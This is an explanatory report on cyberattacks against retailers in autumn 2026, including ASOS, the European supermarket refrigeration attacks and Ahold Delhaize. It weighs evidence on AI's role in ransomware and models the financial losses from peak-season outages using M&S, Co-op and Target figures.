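Resilience saw extortion based on stolen data alone rise from 49% of its extortion claims in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second. Palo Alto Networks found a smaller change in the same direction, with a 15% fall in extortion that relied on encryption. At Coalition, however, criminals both locked systems and stole data in 70% of ransomware claims. The two insurers probably define the categories differently, since a theft without encryption may not count as ransomware.

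In Coalition's claims, attacks that combined encryption with data theft cost $299,000 on average, compared with $138,000 for encryption alone. Some of that gap may exist because criminals steal data from companies that have more of it, and those companies tend to be larger. But the gap suggests that good backups protect a victim from only part of the cost.

The move towards stealing data without encrypting it could make attacks faster but less of a threat to Black Friday sales. Thieves who skip encryption have less to do, which would shorten the times that investigators measure, and they leave the retailer's tills working. The costs come later, from lawsuits and notifying customers, and Resilience describes them as building up over months and years.

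Less is known about losses in 2026. Resilience's report on the first half of the year found no losses from attack routes specific to AI, but it covers the period before the steepest rise in published vulnerabilities. Insurance claims from the autumn will take months to settle. The claims data therefore give little support to the description "more potent" for smaller companies in 2025, and can't yet be used to test it for the weeks Reuters was writing about.

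### The dispute over AI's share of ransomware

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, gave the highest estimate of AI's role. It examined 2,811 attacks from 2023 and 2024. Two of the researchers worked at MIT's Sloan business school and two at Safe Security, a security company.

The paper's title claims much more than the data show. The researchers identified eight groups that they believed used AI, then counted every attack by those groups, which came to 2,272, or 80.83% of the total. A gang that used a chatbot once to polish an email would have all its attacks counted as "AI-driven". The result also depends heavily on a few judgements. Removing LockBit, which accounted for 815 attacks, from the list of AI users would cut the share to 52%. The paper also lists the 2017 WannaCry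 and NotPetya outbreaks as examples of AI-powered attacks, although both spread by conventional means.

The researcher Kevin Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense, and another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT Sloan took the paper down and said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

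Beaumont, who investigates attacks professionally, argued that attackers still usually got in through misused logins and unpatched equipment. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes his conclusion: "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". JADEPUFFER has since made that statement out of date, but one case doesn't support the 80% figure.

A more recent figure from CrowdStrike may have a similar problem. In the headline for its annual report, CrowdStrike announced an 89% surge in "AI-enabled attacks", but in the text below it wrote that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their operations by 89%. If CrowdStrike counted everything those groups did, the figure includes attacks made without AI.

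At the other extreme, Sophos's incident responders could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in the year to October 2025, a deepfake video that the target reported before it did any harm. Sophos thinks criminals used AI more often than that, but says it is nearly impossible to prove that a criminal used AI to write a phishing email. Its single case, like Rapid7's 8%, is therefore best read as a minimum.

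It is hard to tell from a company's logs whether an AI agent carried out an attack, because logs record actions and not the reasons for them. They may show that an account logged in at 2am, searched a list of users and copied a folder. If an AI agent chose those steps, the model was probably running on somebody else's servers, and the victim received only its commands, which a person could also have typed. Speed is a poor clue too, because ordinary scripts also run quickly. The tools may not help either, since AI agents built for attacks often use the same ones that criminals already use.

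An intruder's use of AI sometimes leaves a trace. Mandiant has found malicious programs that contact an AI model while they run, and one that looked for AI tools already installed on the victim's computer. Investigators can spot this only if the logs still exist. Missing logs were the second most common problem in Sophos's cases, and some firewalls kept theirs for only seven days or even 24 hours. Intruders in those cases went unnoticed for a median of three days, by which time a firewall that keeps logs for 24 hours would have deleted its record of the break-in.

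Machine-like behaviour inside a network is no longer a clear sign of an intruder, because legitimate AI agents produce it too, as shopping agents do on websites. CrowdStrike reports that AI agents on its clients' systems now generate 2.5 times as many leads for its investigators as manual activity does.

AI companies, by contrast, can read the instructions but may not learn what happened to the victim. Stolen account keys can also mislead them about who sent a request. When the ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's key, their requests appeared under the name of a legitimate customer, who also paid for them. A reliable estimate of AI's share would require matching AI companies' records with those of investigators and insurers, case by case.

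## The attacks on retailers in autumn 2026 and what part AI played

Between the start of October and Black Friday 2026, at least nine attacks on retailers or their suppliers became public. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate of attack, and news outlets are more likely to report attacks on large, well-known companies. But several cases are documented well enough to show how the criminals got in and whether AI could have saved them much time.

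Criminals might use an AI model to write a message, find a flaw or run the intrusion, which could make an attack faster. They might instead get in through an AI product that the retailer uses, without using any AI themselves.

### ASOS

At about 10am on Tuesday 6 October, people with the ASOS app received a notification headed "ASOS HACKED". *One borrowed login turned the ASOS app into the ransom note* (Heaton, 2026) gives the text. The sender addressed the company's data protection officer and IT staff, claimed to have "fully compromised the Snowflake instance", and threatened a leak unless ASOS made contact. Snowflake is an online service where companies store and analyse data, and an instance is one client's area of it.

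Criminals who steal data often contact the victim privately first, because a company may pay to keep a theft quiet. This attacker gave up that advantage by pressuring ASOS in front of its customers. The company's shares fell 10% that day (Abdulla, 2026, *Asos shares sink on cyberattack*), although ASOS said the incident did not affect its operations.

Two days later, ASOS emailed customers to explain how the attacker got in, as reported in *ASOS Confirms Data Breach Linked to Stolen Employee Credentials* (Poireault, 2026). The attacker had obtained an employee's login "by impersonating a trusted contact" and used it to enter "certain third-party platforms". The attacker sent the notification through the platforms ASOS uses to communicate with customers. It is unclear how long the attacker had access before sending it.

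At first ASOS said only that names, contact details and other basic information might have been exposed. *Incident affecting ASOS customers*, a notice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), repeated this and added that ASOS did not believe the attacker had reached card details or passwords. The attacker then sent the BBC a sample that also contained dates of birth, customer numbers and site searches such as "glamorous wide fit". The BBC did not say whether experts had checked the sample. If it is genuine, it would help a criminal write a convincing fake email from ASOS, because few outsiders would know what a customer had searched for.

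The route from the employee's login to the data is less certain. Snowflake said it had found no compromise of its platform. The attacker told the BBC that they got in through an instance of Simon AI, a marketing platform that uses AI agents and runs on Snowflake's technology. Simon AI promotes its work with ASOS on its website, and Pieter Arntz of the security company Malwarebytes suggested that the platform might be indirectly linked to the attack. In its email, ASOS mentioned "third-party platforms" without naming them.

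All these accounts could be true. A marketing platform has to read customer records to decide who gets which offer, so anyone who logs in with an employee's password may see the same records. The attacker would not need a flaw in the platform or the database behind it, and Snowflake could correctly report that nobody had broken into its systems. But the claim about Simon AI comes from a criminal who was trying to extort money from ASOS.

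Even if the claim is right, the attacker stole the data from Simon AI rather than using Simon AI to steal it. An ordinary marketing database with the same records and login would have been just as useful. ASOS did not say whether the impersonator wrote or telephoned. There is no published evidence of an AI-written message or a cloned voice, and a persuasive person could have deceived one employee without either.

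The attacker, who used the name Xuanye Group, may not belong to an established gang. Anastasia Tikhonova of the security company Group-IB found that the group's Telegram channel was created on the day of the attack. The account behind it had previously used other names, mostly while trading video game items. Criminals can buy or steal old accounts, so somebody else may have been using it then.

Some coverage also mentions a breach affecting 138,828 ASOS customers. Abdullahi (2026) reported that earlier, separate incident on 26 August in *ASOS Account Takeover Attack Exposes Data of 138,828 Customers*. Criminals had logged in to customers' own accounts with credentials stolen elsewhere. The figure does not include customers affected by the October theft, in which a single employee's login gave access to systems holding many customers' records.

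### The French supermarkets

During the night of Sunday 11 October, refrigerators and freezers at hundreds of French supermarkets began to warm up. Attackers had remotely triggered the defrost function, according to *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026). Frost builds up on the cold coils of a commercial freezer, so its controller, a small computer, regularly stops the cooling and briefly warms the coils. The attackers only had to turn this function on and keep it on, and didn't need to lock files or install ransomware.

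French media first counted about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores as victims. The Paris prosecutor's office later put the total at around 700, as Martin (2026) reported in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*. The damage ran to tens of millions of euros, according to *US Warns of 'Ongoing Cyber Threat' to Industrial Refrigeration Systems* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. If the damage was €20 million, the low end of that range, the average would be about €29,000 per victim.

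Supermarkets connect their controllers to the internet so that a technician can check a freezer without driving to the store. On the controllers that the attackers used, the management page was open to the whole internet and had exploitable vulnerabilities. Early reports named only the Danish manufacturer Danfoss, but *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets* (Zorz, 2026) says that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI also listed equipment from Copeland and Dixell.

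Security researchers had warned about such equipment well before the attack. In 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on three vulnerabilities in Danfoss controllers. Researchers at the security company Claroty later counted more than 2,700 of the devices exposed to the internet. They also showed that an attacker could turn off the cooling while the controller kept showing staff normal temperatures. It is not known whether the October attackers used these flaws.

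Danfoss and Copeland said that most of the affected devices were discontinued products that no longer received security updates. Danfoss had announced a year earlier that it would end support for several old products. It cited new European legislation, meant to make products safer, that would have required it to keep providing security updates if it continued to support them. Supermarkets had little reason to replace the equipment because it still cooled food well.

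### The second wave and the American warning

Around midnight on Sunday 1 November, the same thing began to happen in other countries, and stores in Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden reported refrigeration problems (gHale, 2026, *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning*). The victims included Delhaize, Carrefour and Spar in Belgium, and Coop and Ica in Sweden. In Sweden, the attackers set freezers to 50°C, and a store manager told a broadcaster that staff could not change the temperature back.

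The count again grew as reports came in. On the first day, Martin listed more than 50 stores in Belgium, over a dozen in four other countries, and a limited number in Sweden. By the end of the week, Reuters put the total at more than 100. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Danfoss er igen ramt i cyberangreb* (2026) that Danfoss had confirmed the new incidents also involved its products. Nobody has claimed responsibility for either wave, and it is unclear whether the same people carried out both.

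Supermarkets outside France had three weeks to react to the first attack. Stephan Moelans, who runs the Belgian refrigeration company Sabcobel, said most of its customers had moved to a secure connection in that time. The second wave affected about 20 of the hundreds of units Sabcobel manages. This suggests the precaution worked, though Moelans did not say how many of the other units originally had the flaw. In Sweden, Ica said the affected stores had a connection outside the company's central network.

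Sabcobel's technicians began work at 1am, about an hour after the attack started, and were still disconnecting units in the morning. A small shop that found out when its first employee arrived would have lost several more hours. Moelans said a thorough repair requires a physical modification to the units as well as a software update.

On 5 November five American agencies, including CISA and the FBI, warned that every organisation that depends on cold storage should assume it could be a target. They urged operators to take refrigeration controllers off the public internet, separate them from the company's main network and install updates promptly. IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026) notes that the agencies named no manufacturer, specific vulnerability or attacker. Owners of discontinued equipment may have no update to install, so the first two measures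 are more useful to them.

The warning was a response to events in the United States as well as Europe. In August, refrigerators at grocery stores on American military bases had unexplained malfunctions, and Pentagon investigators are treating the failures as a cyberattack. The European attacks also affected blood banks, according to *US Agencies Urge Organizations to Harden Refrigeration Controllers* (Arghire, 2026).

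### Whether the refrigeration attacks needed AI

The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium came closest to linking the refrigeration attacks to AI. Its spokesperson, Katrien Eggers, told Martin that incidents were rising partly because criminals were using AI, and that the change had happened over the previous six months. She described a huge rise in vulnerabilities found and exploited with AI. But she said the centre did not yet know whether AI had played a part in these attacks.

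Attackers could certainly have managed without AI. Danfoss's October 2025 newsletter described a campaign that used one of the company's controllers against Russian supermarkets in early 2022, at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and months before ChatGPT was released. The newsletter also mentioned an attack on 40 stores in Israel. Only the size of the French attack appears to have been new, although the chief executive of Coopérative U called it unprecedented.

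Attackers don't need AI to reach a large number of victims either. An ordinary program that contacted one exposed controller every second would reach all of Claroty's 2,700 devices in 45 minutes. The slow part is learning how an obscure controller works and finding a flaw in it. AI could help with that, particularly if the attackers had to learn the equipment of several manufacturers. But the criminals who apparently used such controllers to send spam already knew how they worked.

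The second wave is even weaker evidence of AI speeding up attacks. Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who had criticised the MIT paper, said that the attackers used the same vulnerability and that many of the freezers were so old that no patch existed. The attackers already had a working exploit, so three weeks was a long time for them. The stores were vulnerable mainly because the controllers were still online.

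### Ahold Delhaize's online orders

On Sunday 11 October, the day of the French attack, websites and apps went down at five American chains owned by the Dutch supermarket group Ahold Delhaize: Food Lion, Hannaford, Stop & Shop, Giant Food and The GIANT Company. They were still down on Tuesday, according to *Ahold Delhaize cyber incident disrupts grocery orders across the East Coast* (Topping, 2026). The stores stayed open. Customers with unfulfilled online orders were due refunds, and some employees had trouble seeing their work schedules and payslips.

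The outage lasted at least three days, but the attackers may not have directly caused all of it, because Ahold Delhaize said it had taken some systems offline to protect its network. On Tuesday it began bringing certain systems back in a controlled way. A company that suspects an intruder has to choose between losing sales immediately and giving the intruder time to do more damage. That choice would be much more expensive in the last week of November.

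Three of the chains sent shoppers to delivery apps such as Instacart, which could still take orders for groceries on the shelves. A retailer that sells only through its own website has no such alternative.

Ahold Delhaize has not disclosed the cause or confirmed that ransomware was involved, so it is not known whether AI played a part. There is also no evidence of a link to the refrigeration attack of the same night, although Delhaize stores in Belgium and Luxembourg were later among the victims of the second refrigeration wave. The American incident affected websites and apps, and the shared timing may be a coincidence, because attackers often strike at weekends.

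### Cases with fewer details

Much less is known about some other incidents. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported on 5 October that the Ukrainian grocery chain ATB had confirmed a cyberattack and that hackers were threatening to leak its data. On 13 October the site reported that the South African clothing company Foschini Group was investigating an attack on the British fashion brands of its subsidiary TFG London, which owns Hobbs, Whistles and Phase Eight. At the end of October, a fashion retailer named Resolve said that hackers had stolen payment card information.

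The Container Store, an American chain that sells storage products, came closest to missing Black Friday. On Friday 20 November, it announced that it had restored its website and systems after a cybersecurity incident, and that the incident had not affected the security of customers' financial data (Jansen, 2026, *The Container Store is back online after cybersecurity incident*). Another week offline would have cost it online sales on the busiest days of the year. The incident is evidence that an attack in the weeks before Black Friday can take a retailer's website offline, but not that AI made the attack faster.

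It is unclear how the attackers got into any of these four companies, so the attacks can't be classified by whether they used AI.

### The breach at Next's supplier

On Monday 23 November, four days before Black Friday, the British clothing and homeware retailer Next disclosed a breach at one of its online suppliers. *Next Supplier Hit by Cyberattack in Latest UK Retail Breach* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reports that someone had gained unauthorised access to some data about the retailer. Next did not name the supplier or specify the data.

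By Next's account, its breach was the least harmful of the better-known cases. Kobie (2026), in *Next data breach*, quotes the company as "confident that Next's own systems have not been compromised". Next called the data "benign" and said that, on its current assessment, nobody could use it to defraud customers or the company. It also said the evidence so far indicated no theft of customers' personal data, but its investigation was continuing.

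ASOS had also described its losses as modest at first, but a sample sent to journalists two days later pointed to a larger theft. Next's account may well be right, but the company depends on its supplier for much of the evidence. The supplier has to work out which files the intruder opened, and its logs may be incomplete.

Next announced the breach at a commercially awkward time, and experts praised it for being open about an incident at its supplier. Next's customers learned about the breach because the company chose to disclose it. Other retailers may use the same supplier, and their customers may not have heard about the breach.

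### The Black Friday weekend

By early December it was too soon to know how many retailers criminals had attacked over the Black Friday weekend. People notice quickly when a national chain's website or tills stop working, but data theft can stay hidden for months because the website keeps taking orders and the criminal may not make contact until later. With the average delay in the British data, the regulator would hear of a Black Friday breach in mid-February.

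Ahold Delhaize's previous incident illustrates the delay. In November 2024 an attack disrupted some of its American pharmacies and online sales, which customers could see at once. The company did not say until April 2025 that investigators believed the intruders had also taken files from its internal systems.

Attacks on small shops are even harder to count. ASOS and Next are listed on the London Stock Exchange and have to tell investors about events that could affect their share price. An independent shop with 15 employees has no such duty, and is unlikely to make the news if an attack takes its website down for two days. If it has no cyber insurance, the attack won't appear in claims data either.

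Sales figures for the weekend can't replace the missing information, because when one shop's website fails, many of its customers buy a similar product elsewhere and the national total barely changes. Website traffic is no better, because bots can raise it while real customers stay away.

The nine cases also can't be used to test CFC's claim of a 50% rise in November. Six became public in October and three in November, but they include every kind of attack, while CFC counted only ransomware claims.

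### Suppliers, connected equipment and AI tools as ways in

The table lists the attacks on which Reuters readers are most likely to have heard claims about AI or the holiday season.

| Case | Way in | What the attackers took or stopped | Duration | Evidence that they used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASOS, 6 October | Employee's login, obtained by impersonation | Customer data; sales continued | Unclear | None published |
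| French supermarkets, 11 October | Refrigeration controllers exposed to the internet | Cooling, at about 700 victims | Began overnight; length of repairs unclear | None published |
| Ahold Delhaize's US chains, 11 October | Not disclosed | Online orders at five chains | At least three days | None published |
| TFG London, reported 13 October | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Supermarkets in seven other countries, 2 November | Same type of controller | Cooling, at more than 100 stores | Began overnight; length of repairs unclear | Belgian agency did not know |
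| The Container Store, restored by 20 November | Unclear | Website and other systems | Unclear | Unclear |
| Next, disclosed 23 November | Breach at an unnamed supplier | Limited company data | Unclear | None published |

In every case with a known way in, the attackers used something that another company supplied, but responsibility was divided differently each time. At ASOS, an employee gave away a login that gave access to the outside platforms, so better checks by ASOS might have prevented the theft. Better employee training at Next would not have prevented its data from being exposed. The supermarkets had the vulnerable controllers in their own buildings but relied on manufacturers and contractors to look after them. Intermarché's parent company said that Danfoss managed the affected systems and that it was up to the supplier to file a criminal complaint.

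A retailer with many suppliers faces a considerable risk even if each of them is careful. Suppose a retailer shares data with 40 companies, each with a 1% chance of a breach per year. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is about 33%. If AI doubled each supplier's risk to 2%, that chance would rise to about 55%. A general increase in attacks could therefore affect retailers through their suppliers even if criminals weren't targeting retailers in particular. The true figures are unknown, and many supplier breaches would be as minor as the one Next describes.

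Connected equipment poses a different problem because it stays in use for so long. A supermarket may keep a freezer for 15 years, but the maker of its controller may stop issuing updates much sooner. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to support products for a period that reflects their expected lifetime. Martin reports that, until then, manufacturers are not legally required to fix the products these attackers targeted.

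Obscurity used to give such equipment some protection, since few criminals would spend weeks studying a freezer controller. An AI model that can read technical manuals and test code makes that work easier, so attacks on unusual equipment may become more common even if AI played no part in the French one. Tills, door locks and heating systems may have similar weaknesses. A shop can reduce this risk by taking most of these devices off the public internet, without having to predict which one criminals will study next.

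The evidence that AI products are becoming a common way to break into retailers' systems is much weaker, consisting of one attacker's claim about one marketing platform. Retailers still have reason to be careful with these products. An AI agent is more useful to a marketing team when it can read more customer records and send messages by itself, but those permissions also make a stolen login more useful to an attacker. A retailer could let the agent draft a campaign but require a second employee to approve any message before it goes to every customer's phone.

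## How an outage in peak season becomes a financial loss

An attack on a retailer can cost money in seven main ways:

- Customers can't buy, and some never come back for what they wanted.
- Food spoils, and seasonal goods lose their value when the season ends.
- Staff work longer hours to do by hand what the systems normally do.
- Specialists investigate the break-in and rebuild the systems.
- The retailer has to tell customers whose data the intruder took.
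- Customers, banks and business partners claim compensation.
- The retailer may pay a ransom.

Maher wrote in 2025 that business interruption is the biggest of these costs. That was true of the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op that year. It is harder to judge for Target, whose published figure leaves out lost sales.

### A formula for the loss

A simple formula covers most of the loss:

Lost gross profit = days down × normal daily sales × (1 − share of sales recovered later) × gross margin

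Total loss = lost gross profit + extra costs

Gross margin is the share of the price left after the shop has paid for the goods. The formula uses margin because a shop that misses a £100 sale still has the item and can sell it another day.

A hypothetical shop sells £100,000 of goods on an ordinary day and £400,000 on a peak day. An attack stops it from trading for five days. A quarter of the customers wait and buy later, the gross margin is 40%, and the extra costs are £150,000.

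| | Ordinary week | Peak week |
|---|---|---|
| Sales missed during the outage | £500,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Sales lost for good | £375,000 | £1,500,000 |
| Lost gross profit | £150,000 | £600,000 |
| Extra costs | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| Total loss | £300,000 | £750,000 |

Sales are four times as high in the peak week as in the ordinary week, but the loss is only two and a half times as high, because investigators and lawyers charge much the same in either week. Each further day offline costs £30,000 in the ordinary week and £120,000 in the peak week. Molony of Aon told Reuters that a peak-season outage can turn "very quickly" into a material loss. In the peak week, this shop would lose as much gross profit in just over a day as in the whole ordinary week.

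The peak figure is probably too low. Fewer customers will wait when they need a present by Christmas, and if only 10% buy later, the loss rises to £870,000. The formula also leaves out any fall in the value of unsold goods. The £1.5 million of lost sales leaves the shop with stock that cost it £900,000, and clearing it in January at 20% below cost would lose another £180,000.

Few outages fall entirely on the busiest days, and the season matters less when an outage is long. If the shop is down for ten days and only five of them are peak days, it loses £900,000, twice the loss from ten ordinary days.

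### Target's bill after the 2013 breach

Reuters's figure of $202 million for Target's holiday breach is the cost after insurance. Target's *Form 10-K* (2017), its annual report to the American financial regulator, reports cumulative expenses of $292 million and insurance recoveries of $90 million, or 31%. A retailer without insurance would have paid the full $292 million, so that figure is more useful in a story about uninsured shops.

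Most of Target's bills came after the holidays. *Target Data Breach Price Tag* (2015), by the American law firm Mintz, gives expenses of $61 million for 2013 and over $191 million for 2014. Insurers paid $44 million towards the first sum and $46 million towards the second. Those two payments make up the whole $90 million that insurers paid, so they paid nothing towards the roughly $40 million of expenses that followed. Target may have reached the limits of its cover.

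The $292 million consists of legal fees, other professional services and the cost of settling claims. It doesn't include the profit Target lost because shoppers stayed away. *Target warns data breach could hurt future profit* (2014), a Reuters story published by PropertyCasualty360, reported that net profit almost halved in the holiday quarter. The breach can't explain all of that, since Target was also running a Canadian chain that sought protection from its creditors a year later. But the company's filing describes 2014 as a "highly promotional period" following the breach, which suggests it cut prices to win customers back. The $292 million also excludes the cost of any such discounts, which go even to shoppers who would have come anyway.

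### Marks & Spencer

The attack on Marks & Spencer (M&S) in April 2025 is a better example of what happens when a retailer can't trade normally. Its chairman, Archie Norman, described the break-in to British MPs in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers got in on Thursday 17 April, partly through another company, by impersonating a specific person whose details they had. M&S noticed them two days later, late in the afternoon of Easter Saturday, and its crisis team met at 10pm.

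M&S then shut down many of its own systems to stop the attackers from going further. Victoria McKenzie-Gould, its corporate affairs director, said more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack. Much of the outage therefore resulted from this defensive shutdown rather than from direct damage.

M&S kept its shops open but suspended online shopping for nearly seven weeks (Insurance Journal, 2025). Customers could not collect online orders from shops again until August. Norman estimated that each week without online trade cost about £10 million in profit. Seven weeks at that rate would come to about £70 million, but M&S expected to lose about £300 million of profit over the year, and its accounts show where much of the rest went.

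Marks & Spencer lost some of the sales after its website had reopened. If online sales had stopped completely for seven of the 26 weeks and then returned to normal, they would have fallen by about 27%. The company's *Interim Results for the 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) reports a fall of 42.9% in online sales of clothing, homeware and beauty products. More than a third of the lost sales therefore came from the slow recovery. The formula's "share recovered later" was in effect negative, because many customers were slow to return.

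Food was another large part of the loss. A calculation based on missed sales would not show it, because M&S's food sales rose 7.8% in those six months. Staff had to allocate stock to shops by hand, which led to more waste and price cuts. The operating margin on food fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. On £4.53 billion of sales, that difference is worth about £140 million, although a new packaging levy accounts for some of it.

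Clothing that arrived late or sold slowly caused a further loss the following winter. Marks & Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) shows that clothing, home and beauty sales grew 0.2% in the second half of the year, but operating profit from them was about £67 million lower than a year earlier, partly because M&S was discounting surplus seasonal stock.

M&S also spent £131.3 million on the incident itself. Of this, £109.3 million went on responding to the attack and restoring systems, and most of the rest went to lawyers and other professional advisers.

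The total depends on how much of the fall in profit the attack caused. M&S's adjusted profit, which leaves out items the company considers exceptional, fell by £209.7 million over the year. Without the insurance money, it would have fallen by £309.7 million, close to the original estimate. Adding the £131.3 million gives about £441 million. The attack did not cause the entire fall, because new taxes and levies cost M&S over £50 million in the first half. But M&S had started the year with growing sales and might have earned more than the year before if the attack had not happened.

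Insurers paid £100 million, or about 23% of that total. Insurance Journal (2025) noted in November that the payment nearly offset the £101.6 million of direct costs M&S had booked by then. That comparison overstates how much the insurance covered because it leaves out lost profit, which S&P Global (2025) put at £324 million in the first half before insurance. S&P concluded that the payment covered only part of the loss. M&S's adjusted profit can also mislead, since it includes the insurance money but not the direct costs.

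The insurance payment would probably have been smaller a year earlier, because M&S had doubled its cover in the year before the attack. Nick Folland, its general counsel, told the MPs that the company had been "insuring for the trivia and not for the catastrophic", and had since agreed to bear the first part of any loss itself in return for cover against the worst case. M&S could absorb the uninsured part because it had entered the year with strong profits and cash. Norman thought the company would have been "kippered" if the attack had come when he first joined.

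M&S was lucky that the attack came in spring, but less lucky than the example of the invented shop suggests. Its clothing, home and beauty sales were about a third higher in the quarter before Christmas than in the spring quarter in the year before the attack. A seven-week outage in November and December would have cost more, but probably not several times as much.

### The Co-op

The criminals who attacked the Co-op that spring also impersonated an employee. The Co-op's digital chief, Robert Elsey, says in Insurance Business' *Co-op chose cybersecurity over insurance* that staff began shutting down the misused accounts within minutes and blocked attempts to reopen them. The attackers still copied the data of all 6.5 million members, and they told the BBC that they had spent a while in the network. Both statements can be true if Elsey was counting from the attackers' first unusual activity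 rather than from when they broke in.

The Co-op also restricted its own systems. According to Rowe's *Co-op cyber comment*, staff went back to manual processes, which left gaps on the shelves, and poorly allocated stock went to waste. The group's funeral homes worked on paper.

In March 2026 the Co-op (2026) put the effect at £285 million in lost revenue and £107 million in lost profit. The lost profit consists of £86 million in lost margin and £21 million in one-off costs. The formula works well here because £86 million is 30% of the lost revenue, a plausible margin for a business that mainly sells groceries.

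The Co-op's loss built up over many months. It had lost £206 million of sales by 5 July (Bhowmik, 2025), so more than a quarter of the year's lost revenue came later. The company says the disruption changed shoppers' habits and affected the number of purchases in its food shops throughout the year. A shopper who can't find milk at the corner shop for two weeks may get used to buying it elsewhere.

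The attack was only one of the Co-op's problems in 2025. Retail Times reported that the Co-op's pre-tax result fell by £171 million, from a £45 million profit to a £126 million loss. Without the estimated effect of the attack, it would still have fallen by £85 million, so attributing the whole fall to the attack would roughly double its estimated cost.

The Co-op had no dedicated cyber insurance. A spokesman told Insurance Business that the Co-op had chosen to spend the money on better security. Its finance chief, Rachel Izzard, had told Reuters that it had the "front-end elements" of cyber insurance, meaning immediate technical help from outside firms, but did not expect to claim for its later losses. Both statements could be true if the Co-op had paid for emergency help but not for cover against lost profit.

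It's unclear whether the Co-op was wrong not to insure against such a loss, though Insurance Business, which writes for people who sell insurance, called the decision a gamble that backfired. If insurance had paid the same share of the Co-op's loss as it did at M&S, the company would have received about £24 million. Whether that justifies years of premiums depends on how much they would have cost. The Co-op's loss was about a quarter of M&S's, perhaps partly because it had spent money on security. But M&S had much more to lose online, where it made a third of its clothing and home sales, so comparing the two companies can't show how much the security helped.

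### The total for both retailers and their partners

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which the British insurance industry set up to assess large attacks, treated the attacks on M&S and Co-op as one event. It estimated the total cost at £270 million to £440 million, according to Computer Weekly's *M&S, Co-op attacks a 'Category 2 cyber hurricane', say UK experts*. The centre rated the event Category 2 on a scale of one to five, with five the most severe.

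The companies' later results point to a higher total of roughly £550 million, with about £441 million at M&S and £107 million at the Co-op. That is a quarter above the top of the centre's range. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* explains that the centre also included losses at suppliers and franchisees, which should have made its figure larger. The centre published its estimate while M&S was still recovering, before anyone could know how much summer stock would remain unsold or how slowly customers would return.

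Its assessment also used consumer spending data, which help convert a partial outage into the formula's "days down". Average daily spending at M&S fell 22% while online shopping was unavailable. Over nearly seven weeks, that equals about ten days without sales. At the Co-op, spending fell 11% in the first 30 days, which equals just over three days without sales.

Businesses that were not attacked also lost money. Central Co-op, an independent society now called OurCoop, ran short of stock because of the attack on the Co-op Group. After an insurance payment of £4.85 million, it was still £3.234 million worse off from lost food sales and extra costs, according to Co-op News' *OurCoop trading profit halves to £4.3m in hard year*. Its insurance therefore covered about 60% of the loss. The Co-op Group, which is much larger, had no insurance for lost profit.

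### Recovery costs at mid-sized retailers

M&S and the Co-op are far bigger than the retailers in CFC's warning, but Sophos surveys companies with 100 to 5,000 employees. The retailers in its 2025 survey spent an average of $1.65 million (about £1.26 million at the November 2026 exchange rate) on recovery, 40% less than the $2.73 million in the previous survey. Many of the attacks took place in 2024.

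About half of them (51%) had recovered within a week, up from 46%, so five days offline is a reasonable assumption for the invented shop, although the other half took more than a week.

Sophos's average predates 2026 and may reflect a few very expensive cases. Coalition's average ransomware loss was much lower, at $262,000, but it covers all industries and many smaller companies. An independent shop with 15 employees should expect a cost closer to Coalition's figure than to Sophos's, and possibly well below both.

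Some losses are hard to quantify. Among the retailers whose data the attackers encrypted, 37% had security or IT staff absent because of stress or mental health problems related to the attack, and 26% replaced the team's leaders. A shop that loses its most experienced technician in early December will probably take longer to restore its remaining systems.

### How a faster attack changes the loss

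The attacker's speed can affect the loss indirectly, by changing how many days the retailer is down. An intruder who reaches only the website may stop online orders for two days, but one who also has time to reach the stock database and the backups may stop the whole business for much longer.

If staff at the invented shop contain the attack early and restore trade in two days, a peak-week attack costs £390,000 instead of £750,000. Early containment therefore saves £360,000, compared with £90,000 in an ordinary week. If staff manage this in half of all peak-week attacks, the average loss is £570,000. If faster intruders reduce that share to a quarter, the average loss rises 16%, to £660,000.

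The increase is larger if early containment prevents an outage altogether. Suppose a contained attack costs only £50,000, for an investigation. The average loss then rises from £400,000 to £575,000, or 44%. The worst case stays at £750,000 in both versions, so the average rises only because faster attacks make that outcome more common.

The speed of an attack also matters only if someone is there to respond. The attackers at M&S had about two days before the company noticed them, so an intruder who needed 40 hours could have finished, as could one who needed four. A faster attack does the most harm where defenders would have stopped a slower one just in time, which is more likely at a retailer that monitors its network at night than at one that doesn't.

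Staff who know that an intruder can spread within minutes also have less time to find out which systems are safe. They may shut down everything, including systems the intruder would never have reached. Each unnecessary day of shutdown in peak week costs the invented shop £120,000.

Restoring systems safely takes longer than shutting them down. Early in its recovery, M&S banned remote work on its systems, so everyone working on them had to be inside a protected data centre. Norman said this took longer than using several outside firms around the world. Safe restoration accounts for most of a long outage, and an attacker's AI tools don't change how long it takes.

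A slow recovery also weakens the case for paying a ransom. M&S first heard directly from its attackers about a week after the break-in, when its systems already needed rebuilding. Norman would not say whether the company had paid, but he told the MPs that a victim should ask what it would get for the money. Still, 58% of retailers in Sophos's survey whose data was encrypted paid and got data back, and the median payment was $1 million. But if a retailer needs most of a week to rebuild whether or not it pays, paying saves fewer days of trade than the criminals' deadline suggests, even in late November.

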